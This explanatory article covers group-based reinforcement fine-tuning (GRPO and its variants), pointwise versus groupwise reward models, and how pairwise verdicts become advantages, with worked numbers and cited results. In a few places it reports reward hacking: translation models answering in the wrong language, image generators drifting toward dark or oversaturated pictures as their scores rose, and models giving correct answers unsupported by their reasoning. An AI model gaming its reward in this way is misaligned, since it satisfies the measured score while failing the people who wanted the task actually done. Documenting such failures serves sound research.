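# Groupwise and pointwise reward models, and how several rewards are combined into one advantage

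## How group-based fine-tuning turns rewards into updates

Group-based fine-tuning is a family of methods for improving a generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, after its initial training. The model produces several outputs for the same prompt, and each output receives a number called a reward. Training then makes the outputs that did better than the rest of the group more likely and the others less likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own attempts rather than from examples to copy. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model on mathematics problems. Developers have since applied it to models that generate images and video.

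In group-based fine-tuning, developers must choose whether a reward model scores each output alone or compares the outputs in a group with each other. Many runs also use more than one reward, which developers must combine into a single training signal.

### One turn of the loop

Leaving aside refinements, a GRPO run repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. For each prompt, sample G outputs from the current model. These G outputs are the group. They differ because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to the probabilities it has computed.
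3. Compute a reward for every output.
4. Turn the G rewards into G advantages. An advantage is a signed number that sets how strongly the update makes an output more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative).
5. Change the model's parameters accordingly, and start again with the updated model.

*DeepSeekMath* used G = 64 and about 144,000 training questions, and updated the model once after each round of sampling. The model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

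The core of step 5 is one expression:

update direction = average over the group of Aᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here x is the prompt, yᵢ the i-th output, Aᵢ its advantage, and π(yᵢ | x) the probability the model gives that output. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest, so a positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction and a negative one moves them the opposite way. In GRPO, an output has a positive advantage if its reward is above the group's mean (Sullivan and Koller, 2026, *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*) and a negative advantage if it is below. Every token of an output gets the same advantage.

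GRPO uses clipping to remove the incentive to move a token's probability too far from its value at sampling time, and a penalty to discourage drift from a fixed reference copy of the model. With only one update per round of sampling, clipping has no effect because the probabilities have not changed since sampling.

Image generators need one change to this loop. A flow-matching model turns random noise into a picture by following a learned velocity field. The path from a given starting noise is deterministic, so the steps have no probabilities to raise or lower. Flow-GRPO, which *Flow-Factory* (Ping, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes in its software framework, adds fresh noise during generation. Sampling then explores different pictures and each step has a log-probability, so the rest of the loop stays the same.

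### A reward model learned from comparisons

For some tasks, a simple rule can supply the reward. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 if an output contained the correct final answer to a mathematics question and 0 otherwise. No such rule exists for how helpful a reply is or how good a picture looks, so developers usually train a reward model on human judgments. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes collecting these judgments through pairwise comparisons, ratings and rankings of longer lists, with pairwise comparison among the simplest and most common methods.

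A comparison records only which of two outputs a person preferred. To get scores out of such records, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. It assigns each item a hidden positive strength p and puts the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, the formula becomes

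P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 3 about 95%.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to fit this. The developer takes a language model and adds a small output layer that produces one number from the model's final internal state. For every recorded comparison the network scores the preferred output and the rejected output, each together with its prompt, and training reduces the loss

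−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the preferred output scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, it is about 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred output's score relative to the rejected one's. The network scores each output separately, and the two are compared only when the loss subtracts one score from the other, so after training the network can score a single output on its own.

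InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), had a reward model of this sort. It was trained on comparisons, but the finished model took a prompt and one response and returned one number. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the developers split each ranking into all of its pairs, six for four responses and 36 for nine. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together.

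### From rewards to advantages

The simplest choice for the advantage would be the reward itself, which works on average but is noisy. If the four outputs in a group receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the update makes all four more likely, including the worst, because all four rewards are positive. The update is stronger for better outputs, but it takes many samples for that difference to reliably favor them.

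Subtracting a baseline from every reward fixes much of this without changing the average update. This is because, for a fixed number b, the expected value of b × ∇ log π equals b times the gradient of the sum of all output probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. For this to hold, the baseline must not depend on the output whose reward it corrects.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm before GRPO, gets its baseline from a value model (also called a critic), a second network trained to predict how much reward is still to come. The value model is typically about as large as the model in training, so it takes extra memory and computation, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the end. GRPO drops the value model and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. It can still use a learned reward model, as *DeepSeekMath*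 did, but people sometimes confuse dropping the value model with dropping the reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), for instance, describes GRPO as needing no estimated reward model, which is true only of runs with a rule-based reward.

The GRPO advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where mean and std (the standard deviation) run over the G rewards of the group. For rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6 the mean is 3 and the deviations are −2, −1, 0 and 3. Their squares add up to 14, a quarter of that is 3.5, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 1.87. The advantages are therefore about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The output that earned 3 gets no push at all, because it was exactly average. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, whatever units the reward came in.

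REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) is older. Kool and colleagues proposed it in 2019, and Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought it to language models trained on human preferences. Its baseline for an output is the average reward of the other outputs only:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1).

RLOO's baseline for each output excludes that output's reward, so the condition in the argument above holds strictly and the estimate is unbiased. Like GRPO, it needs no value model. In experiments with Llama and Pythia models on dialogue and summarization data, Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO outperformed both PPO and a method that samples a group of outputs and trains only on the best one. They attribute its advantage over the second method to its use of every sample, including the bad ones.

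Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), from Liu and colleagues, keeps the group mean and removes the division:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r).

Multiplying the Dr. GRPO advantage by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of outputs in the group, gives the RLOO advantage exactly. The factor is 4/3 for four outputs and about 1.02 for 64, and a change in the learning rate can make up for this constant factor.

| Reward | GRPO | RLOO | Dr. GRPO |
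|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.07 | −2.67 | −2 |
| 2 | −0.53 | −1.33 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.60 | 4 | 3 |

Within one group the three columns are proportional, so the choice between them affects only how groups are weighted relative to each other. If seven of eight answers to a question are right and the reward is right-or-wrong, the standard deviation is 0.33 and GRPO multiplies the deviations by about 3. If four are right and four wrong, the standard deviation is 0.5 and GRPO multiplies them by 2. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore increases the weight of questions the model nearly always or almost never gets right, relative to evenly split ones. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias.

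Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the evenly split group's relative lead in total advantage but does not reverse it. Ignoring signs, the advantages add up to 8 in the even group and about 5.3 in the lopsided group. Without the division, the totals would be 4 and 1.75. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, claims that the formula gives the almost-decided prompts the largest advantages. That holds for the lopsided group's single wrong answer, whose advantage is −2.65, compared with −1 for a wrong answer in the even group, but the seven right answers get only 0.38 each. The even group's larger total is consistent with *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), which proves that for right-or-wrong rewards the group's standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update.

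Dr. GRPO also corrects how the loss treats length. The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each output, so a wrong answer with advantage −1 gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. This encourages longer wrong answers. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed constant instead. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on MATH questions, using a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Outputs kept growing under GRPO after the reward had begun to level off, but not under Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test sets while maintaining reasoning performance. Because the comparison changed both the length term and the standard deviation, it cannot isolate the effect of dropping the standard deviation, but the difference in length is probably due to the length term.

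Developers use different versions of this calculation. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that the open language model OLMo 3 was trained without dividing by the standard deviation, while Mistral's Magistral was trained by subtracting the group mean and then rescaling the advantages over the whole minibatch. For length normalization, Sullivan and Koller report that common software packages now average the loss over all tokens rather than output by output.

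### Adding a constant changes nothing

Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the result of any of the three formulas, and the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 100 to every reward in the worked example gives 101, 102, 103 and 106, with a mean of 103. The deviations are still −2, −1, 0 and 3, and the standard deviation is also unchanged, so every number in the table stays the same.

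This matters because a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, and each comparison is between outputs for the same prompt. The training data therefore doesn't determine how scores for one prompt should compare with scores for another, so a score of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another is not evidence that the model did better on the first. Before training InstructGPT with PPO, OpenAI shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. A group-relative method cancels any such shift automatically, and *DeepSeekMath* cites the fit with comparison-trained reward models as an advantage of GRPO.

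Doubling every reward leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged but doubles those of RLOO and Dr. GRPO. This difference matters when a run adds several rewards on different scales.

If all outputs in a group earn the same reward, whether high or low, every deviation is zero and the reward gives no signal for that prompt. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards these zero-variance groups. OLMo 3 also discards them and draws new groups to replace them.

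### Pointwise and groupwise reward models

Pointwise and groupwise reward models differ in what they take as input when they score. Using comparisons in the reward model's training data or in the computation of the advantage does not determine that input.

A reward model that scores outputs one at a time can be trained on almost any form of data. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) trained one reward model on ratings from 1 to 7, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and another on pairwise preferences. Both return a single number for a single response. *UltraFeedback* (2023) combines the two kinds of data. It uses a pairwise loss, but where ratings exist, the preferred output has to outscore the other by a margin that depends on the difference between their ratings. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) analyzes reward models learned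 from rankings of K responses, and these models also assign a reward to one response to one prompt.

Ping and colleagues draw the line in code. Their framework defines two interfaces:

- A pointwise reward model offers score(x), which takes one output (with its prompt) and returns one number.
- A groupwise reward model offers rank(x₁, …, xₖ), which takes k outputs for the same prompt and returns k numbers, one for each.

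They report that existing frameworks typically support only pointwise reward models. They say that Pref-GRPO, a text-to-image method that uses pairwise preferences, needs groupwise ones.

We can tell a groupwise reward model from a pointwise one by replacing one output in the group and checking whether the rewards of the others can change. If a pointwise model gives rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, as before, and we replace the best output with one that earns 2, the output that earned 3 still earns 3. But its GRPO advantage rises from 0 to about 1.41, because the mean falls to 2 and the standard deviation to 0.71. GRPO ordinarily computes group-relative advantages from pointwise rewards in this way.

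With a groupwise model, the swap could change the reward of 3 itself, because that reward depended on the other outputs in the group. The k rewards then go through the same formulas as any others. The rest of the group therefore affects an output's advantage both through its reward and through the mean and standard deviation.

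## Deciding whether to score samples alone or compare them

A pointwise reward model is simpler to build than a groupwise one, and GRPO already compares pointwise scores within each group. Developers who use groupwise models argue that pointwise scores are too unreliable for that comparison. The scores of similar outputs may differ by little more than noise or put the outputs in the wrong order, and a judge's standard may shift from one call to the next.

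### Small score gaps and full-size advantages

Images that a model generates from one prompt often look alike, and a pointwise reward model then gives them nearly equal scores. Suppose four images score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05. The mean is 3.02, the deviations are −0.02, −0.01, 0 and 0.03, and the standard deviation is about 0.0187. Dividing the deviations by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 would give the same advantages, because their deviations and standard deviation are both a hundred times larger.

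Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage". To derive it, write dᵢ for an output's reward minus the group mean, and s for the group's standard deviation. The GRPO advantage is dᵢ/s. Because s is the same for every output in the group, it comes out of the average:

update direction = (1/s) × average over the group of dᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

GRPO divides each reward's deviation from the group mean by s, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Since s measures the size of those deviations, they shrink together, and the squares of the group's advantages always average 1 unless all the rewards are equal. The claim that the update grows in proportion to 1/s is therefore wrong, because it assumes the deviations stay fixed while s falls. A tightly clustered group gets an update of ordinary size, which is still a problem because the group counts for as much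 as one with real differences in quality.

Magnifying small score gaps, as GRPO does, is useful if the gaps reflect real differences between images. If they reflect a quirk of the reward model, training reinforces the quirk. For example, if a reward model adds 0.01 to the score of darker images, the darker of two otherwise equally scored images will rank higher. In experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues, training with a reward model called UnifiedReward pushed the image generator toward unnaturally dark pictures while the measured reward rose throughout. Training with another, HPSv2, pushed it toward oversaturated pictures.

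Judges can also be random, as when a language model writes an assessment before it gives a score. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, derived a bound for this case while studying language models that act over several turns. They treat each reward as the output's true average reward plus random noise with variance v. For a group of G outputs, with advantages divided by the standard deviation s, the expected squared error of the estimated update is at least

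(1/G) × (v / s²) × E‖∇ log π‖²,

where the last factor is the average squared length of the gradient. The noise multiplies each output's gradient, which contributes v times that squared length. Averaging over G independent outputs divides the error by G, and dividing the advantages by s divides the squared error by s².

Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its variance v is 0.0001. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a variance s² of 3.5, and noise makes up about 0.003% of it. Rewards of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05 have a variance of 0.00035, and noise makes up about 29% of it. This share, v/s², cannot exceed 1 because s² includes the noise.

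Dividing by s scales signal and noise equally, so it does not change the signal-to-noise ratio inside a group. Wang, Gui and colleagues show that this ratio is at most √G × s/√v, so it is low when a group's rewards are clustered. The division matters because it gives these noisy groups the same weight in the batch as informative ones.

A developer can reduce that weight without changing the reward model. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, gives advantages of −0.02, −0.01, 0 and 0.03 to the clustered group, a hundredth of those it gives to the spread-out group. A developer can also drop the groups with the least variance. Wang, Gui and colleagues kept the highest-variance groups until they covered 90% of the batch's total variance. With GRPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the best success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.1% to 21.1%, but lowered it on FrozenLake,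 a navigation task, from 70.9% to 67.9%.

With Dr. GRPO, filtering changed results on the four tasks by between −0.4 and +1.4 points, which fits the idea that Dr. GRPO already gives such groups little weight. But filtering raised PPO's score on Sokoban by 16 points, and PPO doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, so the division cannot be the whole explanation. Wang, Gui and colleagues mainly blame the loss terms that don't depend on the reward, such as the penalty for drifting from the reference model. These terms stay equally strong when the reward signal is weak, so they dominate the update.

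High variance doesn't guarantee a useful signal either. When the researchers made FrozenLake's outcomes more random, filtering stopped helping at 80% randomness and above.

Wang, Li and colleagues object that shrinking or clipping the advantages only slows the damage, because training still rewards any rise in the score, including rises caused by the reward model's biases. They replace the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons, but win rates still get magnified. If a judge strictly ranks four equally good images, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and GRPO turns these into advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Comparison helps only if the judge can pick the better of two similar outputs more reliably than it can score each one.

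### Outputs in the wrong order

In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue for comparing samples in machine translation. GRPO reinforces samples that score above their group's average, so in their view, ranking any worse translation above a better one misleads training.

The harm from an inversion depends on which samples the judge swaps. Suppose four translations have correct rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the judge swaps the two worst, both still get negative advantages, so the error is mild. If it swaps the two best, the best translation gets an advantage of 0 and the second best gets 1.60. If it swaps the best and the worst, training makes the best translation less likely and the worst more likely.

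According to the researchers, a language model that judges translations one at a time makes two kinds of error. It misses fine differences in wording, and it accepts fluent translations that get the meaning wrong because it has no better version to compare them with. Both errors cause what they call score saturation, where many candidates get the highest possible score. Across seven test sets, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the top score to 28–64% of translations when it judged them separately and 22–40% when it judged them together. For DeepSeek-R1, the ranges were 19–47% and 3–13%. At worst, every translation in a group gets the same score, so the group has zero variance.

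Their own model, the Group Relative Reward Model (GRRM), reads the source text and all the candidate translations in one call. It writes a comparative analysis, then a ranking, and then a score for each candidate that must agree with the ranking. The researchers built it from Qwen2.5-7B in two stages:

1. They trained it to imitate Gemini-2.5-Pro's joint judgments of about 18,800 Chinese–English examples, each with two to four candidate translations.
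2. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the share of candidate pairs in the correct order. A tie counts as correct only if the reference judgment is also a tie. A further reward favored score gaps of the right size.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each judge ordered correctly. The average covers six sets with human quality ratings or human reference translations. One is a challenge set of idioms, slang and specialist terms, in which the judge is correct if it prefers an expert's translation to a machine's.

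| Judge | Average, alone | Average, together | Challenge set, alone | Challenge set, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 56.2 | 70.1 | 51.3 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.7 | 67.7 | 47.2 | 81.8 |
| Trained 7B judge that writes an analysis | 48.6 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 73.9 |
| Trained 7B Bradley-Terry model | 62.1 | – | 58.8 | – |

Every judge tested both ways did better when it scored candidates together than when it scored them alone. Part of the gap probably comes from ties, since a judge that gives two unequal translations the same top score gets that pair wrong. The Bradley-Terry model rarely produces ties because it returns a finely graded number. It scored each candidate alone and still came within 2.3 points of GRRM on average, though it was weak on the challenge set.

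Yang and colleagues then used different rewards to train a translation model in groups of four. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the results:

| Reward used in training | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| BLEURT, which compares with a human translation | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
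| Pointwise judge that writes an analysis | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The choice of reward made little difference for translation into English. The large failures came from reward hacking under the Bradley-Terry model and the pointwise judge, where the translation model tended to answer in English when the task called for another language. GRRM prevented this, presumably because most groups contained at least one output in the right language. A simple rule checking each output's language would probably have prevented it too.

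BLEURT scores each translation separately, and it stayed within 2.5 points of GRRM in every column, so these results favor joint judging over reference-free pointwise judging, but not over pointwise scoring in general. The illusory advantage probably had little effect on them, because the researchers dropped the division by the standard deviation when they trained the reward model and largely reused that configuration for the translation model.

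### Standards that shift between calls

A judge that scores eight outputs in eight separate calls may be strict in one call and lenient in another. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, measured this inconsistency on 500 prompts about images, with eight outputs each. They had a language model judge the outputs four times, both by scoring each one separately and by ranking them together. The variance in an output's reward across repeats averaged 0.026 for separate scoring and 0.016 for joint ranking.

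Both kinds of reward span a range of width 1, so the figures are roughly comparable. However, the joint ranking covers only outputs with a correct final answer, and all others always get a ranking reward of zero. If the average includes those outputs, some of the difference comes from the zeros rather than from a steadier judge. The variance also corresponds to v in the RAGEN-2 bound, where its ratio to the spread of rewards within the group matters. A judge that gave every output 0.5 would have no variance, but it would be useless because it couldn't distinguish better outputs from worse ones.

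The study mainly aimed to improve reasoning. A model rewarded only for correct final answers can learn to reach them through reasoning that doesn't support them. In one example, the model derived −11 but gave the correct answer, 10. Jia and colleagues kept the reward for a correct answer and added a second one for the quality of the reasoning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the second reward and tested both versions on five benchmarks. The last column counts a correct answer only if the reasoning agrees with it.

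| Training reward | Accuracy | Accuracy with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Correct answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Correct answer plus separate scores | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Correct answer plus joint ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Separate scoring produced about two thirds of the improvement in consistent reasoning but almost none of the improvement in accuracy. Joint ranking led on four of the five benchmarks and trailed by 0.2 points on the other. With 500 questions from each benchmark, the sampling error on each five-benchmark average is about one percentage point, so joint ranking's 2.1-point lead in accuracy is suggestive but not large.

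The two methods also differ in which outputs the judge's assessment affects. Jia and colleagues add the separate score, between 0 and 1, to the reward of every output, right or wrong. A wrong answer with polished reasoning can therefore earn almost as much as a correct answer with poor reasoning. Joint ranking moves reward only between correct answers, each of which earns at least 0.5, while wrong answers earn 0. Adding separate scores only to correct answers would show how much of the gain comes from comparison itself.

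### When scoring alone is the better choice

If a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code with tests, comparing answers adds little. When all four answers to a question are wrong, a checker gives each 0, and GRPO makes no update. A judge that must rank them gives the least bad one an advantage of about 1.34, so the model learns to produce that wrong answer more often. Jia and colleagues avoided this by ranking only the answers that passed the check.

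The same problem arises whenever quality has to reach an absolute threshold. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GRRM may give a high relative score to the best of several poor translations, and suggest adding an absolute constraint. A pointwise reward solves this problem only if the developer uses its absolute level before GRPO subtracts the group mean, for example by turning the threshold into a pass-or-fail reward or by discarding groups that fall below it.

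Pointwise rewards can also show how prompts differ from each other. A developer can use the average of a checker's rewards to see which questions are hard and whether the model is improving. Strict rankings of four outputs can't show this because their average is always the same. Their standard deviation is always the same too, so a variance filter like the one in RAGEN-2 can't use them to sort prompts. But scoring outputs separately doesn't guarantee a common scale across prompts. A checker has one, and a judge with a fixed scoring guide may come close, but a reward model trained on comparisons does not.

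### The cost of judging a group

The number of calls to the judge depends on how many outputs it gets in each call. To estimate how many tokens it processes, suppose the prompt has 200 tokens and each output has 1,000.

| Method | Calls for G outputs | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 64 | Tokens read at G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each output alone | G | 4 | 8 | 64 | 9,600 |
| Compare all pairs | G(G − 1)/2 | 6 | 28 | 2,016 | 61,600 |
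| Rank all outputs together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8,200 |

To cancel any preference for the output shown first, a judge can compare each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons. Comparing all pairs is practical for groups of four but hardly practical for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

Joint ranking rules out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the judge has to handle one long input and keep all the outputs apart. Yang and colleagues trained GRRM on groups of at most four candidates and warn that its accuracy may fall for much larger groups. Joint ranking saves computation only when the alternative is a judge that writes. Yang and colleagues note that GRRM is more efficient than a pointwise judge that writes an analysis for every output, but less efficient than a reward model that computes a score directly.

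### A pointwise judge trained on pairs

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, ICML 2026) aims to combine the efficiency of pointwise scoring with the accuracy of comparison. It trains a judge that reads one response, writes a critique and gives a score. The judge is trained on about 21,000 human preference pairs, the same kind of data that a Bradley-Terry reward model needs.

For each pair, the judge writes four critiques of the preferred response and four of the rejected one, each with a score. In the version that worked best, a score for the preferred response gets a reward of 1 if it is above the rejected response's average score, and −1 otherwise. A score for the rejected response gets 1 if it is below the preferred response's average. If people found the preferred response much better, each score has to be above or below the other response's average by a margin.

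Suppose the judge gives the preferred response scores of 7, 8, 6 and 9, which average 7.5, and the rejected response scores of 5, 7, 6 and 8, which average 6.5. With no margin, the judge's reward is 1 for the preferred response's 7, 8 and 9 and −1 for its 6. For the rejected response, the reward is 1 for the 5, 7 and 6 and −1 for the 8. GRPO then updates the judge, treating each set of four scores as a group.

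Training collapsed with a smoother reward that grew with the gap between the scores, because the judge kept widening that gap even after it had the order right.

The lay summary of *IRPM* for the conference claims accuracy that matches strong pairwise methods at a fraction of the cost. The detailed results only partly support this:

- Averaged over four benchmarks for reward models, the 32-billion-parameter judge scored 77.2%, compared with 81.8% for the best pairwise judge of that size.
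- Averaging eight scores per response raised it to 81.4%. For a group of eight outputs, that takes 64 calls, more than the 28 needed to compare all pairs.
- In a comparison on the same training data and two of the benchmarks, it scored 77.1%, a pairwise judge 77.7% and a Bradley-Terry model 71.6%. The pointwise judge was behind the pairwise one on the first benchmark (79.6% to 84.3%) and ahead on the second (74.6% to 71.1%).

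Averaging helps partly because it breaks ties. The judge gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of cases when it scored each response once, and in 0.47% when it averaged eight scores for each.

For group-based training, the most important test of a judge is how good a model it produces. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several judges and tested it on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. A pointwise judge giving one score per output raised accuracy from 47.9% to 54.0%, higher than with a pairwise judge called RRM. For each group of eight outputs, the pointwise judge needed only 8 evaluations, while RRM made 32 comparisons. With four scores per output, the pointwise judge also used 32 evaluations, and accuracy reached 56.6%, higher than with a second pairwise judge, RM-R1.

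Judging took 210 seconds per training step with the pointwise judge, compared with 560 with RM-R1. The pointwise judge took 22 hours longer to train but saved 61 hours in the run that used it. The Bradley-Terry model was faster still, but the policy trained with it did worse than the one trained with the pointwise judge.

These results weaken the case for comparing outputs during training, because much of the benefit may come from comparisons in the judge's own training data. They don't fully refute it, because the researchers did not compare their judge with joint ranking in these runs, and a judge trained on pairs may still score different prompts on different scales.

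### Matching reward models to tasks

| Task or need | Suitable reward model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with known answers, code with tests | Pointwise, by rule | A program can check each answer, and ranking would reinforce the best of several wrong ones |
| Required language, format or minimum quality | Pointwise, as pass or fail | The requirement must hold even when the whole group fails it |
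| Quality of reasoning behind correct answers | Pointwise check, then joint ranking of the answers that pass | The check treats all correct answers alike, and ranking separates them |
| Translation with a human reference | Pointwise, scored against the reference | The reference gives every output the same standard at low cost |
| Translation or writing without a reference, in small groups | Groupwise, by joint ranking | Errors and fine differences are easier to detect side by side |
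| Images that get nearly equal scores | Groupwise, by pairwise comparison | Small biases in the scores would otherwise decide the advantages |
| Open-ended answers in large groups | Pointwise, trained on pairs | The number of calls grows with G and not with its square |
| Choosing prompts or tracking progress | Pointwise, on a scale fixed for all prompts | Rankings within a group carry no information about other groups |
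| Variety among the outputs | Groupwise | Variety is a property of the group, so no output has it alone |

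## Turning comparisons within a group into rewards

A judge that compares outputs returns verdicts such as "A is better than B", but the GRPO formula needs one number per output. A developer can get those numbers by counting each output's wins against all the others, running a tournament, comparing every output with one reference, or asking for a full ranking in one call. Ranks can also come from pointwise scores, without any comparisons. These methods differ in how many judge calls they need and in how the judge's mistakes affect the rewards.

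### Win rates over all pairs

Pref-GRPO, the text-to-image method of Wang, Li and colleagues, compares every pair of images in a group. Each image's reward is its win rate:

wᵢ = (comparisons that output i wins) / (G − 1)

GRPO then turns the win rates into advantages as usual.

Suppose a group contains four outputs, and the judge's six pairwise verdicts all agree with the ranking A, B, C, D from best to worst. The win rates are then 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their mean is 1/2 and their standard deviation is about 0.373, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

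Every strict order of four outputs gives these four numbers. The best output, A, gets 1.34 and the worst, D, gets −1.34, whether A is excellent and D is unreadable or they differ only by a comma. Each larger group size also has a fixed set of numbers. The best output's advantage is √(3(G − 1)/(G + 1)), which is 1.53 for eight outputs and 1.63 for 16, and never exceeds 1.73. Win rates therefore limit the effect of an extreme score, whereas with pointwise scores a single outlier in a group of eight can reach an advantage of √7, or 2.65.

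Fixed advantages also hide whether the whole group is good or bad. Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment*, object to this in group-relative methods generally, including those with pointwise scores. Leaving aside a weight that varies over the steps of image generation, their advantage is

Aᵢ = (Qᵢ − mean(Q)) / std(Q) + k × Qᵢ,

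where Qᵢ is an estimate of the image's reward and k is a constant. The second term survives when all the images score alike, and it is larger for a good group than for a bad one. Win rates can't supply such a term because their average is always one half when there are no ties, so a developer who wants it still needs a pointwise score.

### What Pref-GRPO achieved

Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. Their pairwise judge was UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons before giving a verdict. For comparison, they trained the same generator on pointwise scores from HPSv2, from HPSv2 plus CLIP (a measure of how well an image matches its text), and from UnifiedReward.

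The main test was UniGenBench, which the same researchers built. It has 600 prompts, each with one to five specific requirements, and Gemini-2.5-Pro checks whether the generated images meet them. On a sample of 400 checks, its answers matched the majority vote of five human annotators 83% of the time. GenEval and T2I-CompBench also test whether images follow their prompts, and the last four columns measure image quality.

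| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | UnifiedReward | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 | 3.04 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 | 3.09 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 | 3.08 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 | 3.14 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
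| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | – | 3.20 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 | 3.26 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO scored highest on every measure. It improved most over the UnifiedReward run in rendering text inside images (47.13 against 34.44) and on prompts that require logical reasoning (44.09 against 32.05). It also avoided the over-saturation seen under HPSv2, where image quality collapsed around step 160, and the gradual darkening seen under UnifiedReward.

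The image-quality columns are weak evidence, though. The HPSv2 run beat the starting model on all four even though its images were over-saturated, so these measures evidently miss that kind of damage. The run trained on UnifiedReward's score also finished below Pref-GRPO on that score, which is odd because a run that over-optimized a reward would normally score higher on it.

Comparing all pairs added little time. With groups of eight, judging took 7 seconds per training step, compared with 3 seconds for pointwise scoring. With groups of 16, it took 22 seconds, compared with 5. Comparing all pairs in a group of 16 takes 7.5 times as many judge calls as pointwise scoring, but the judge ran on separate hardware and handled many calls in parallel.

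### How much the win rates themselves contributed

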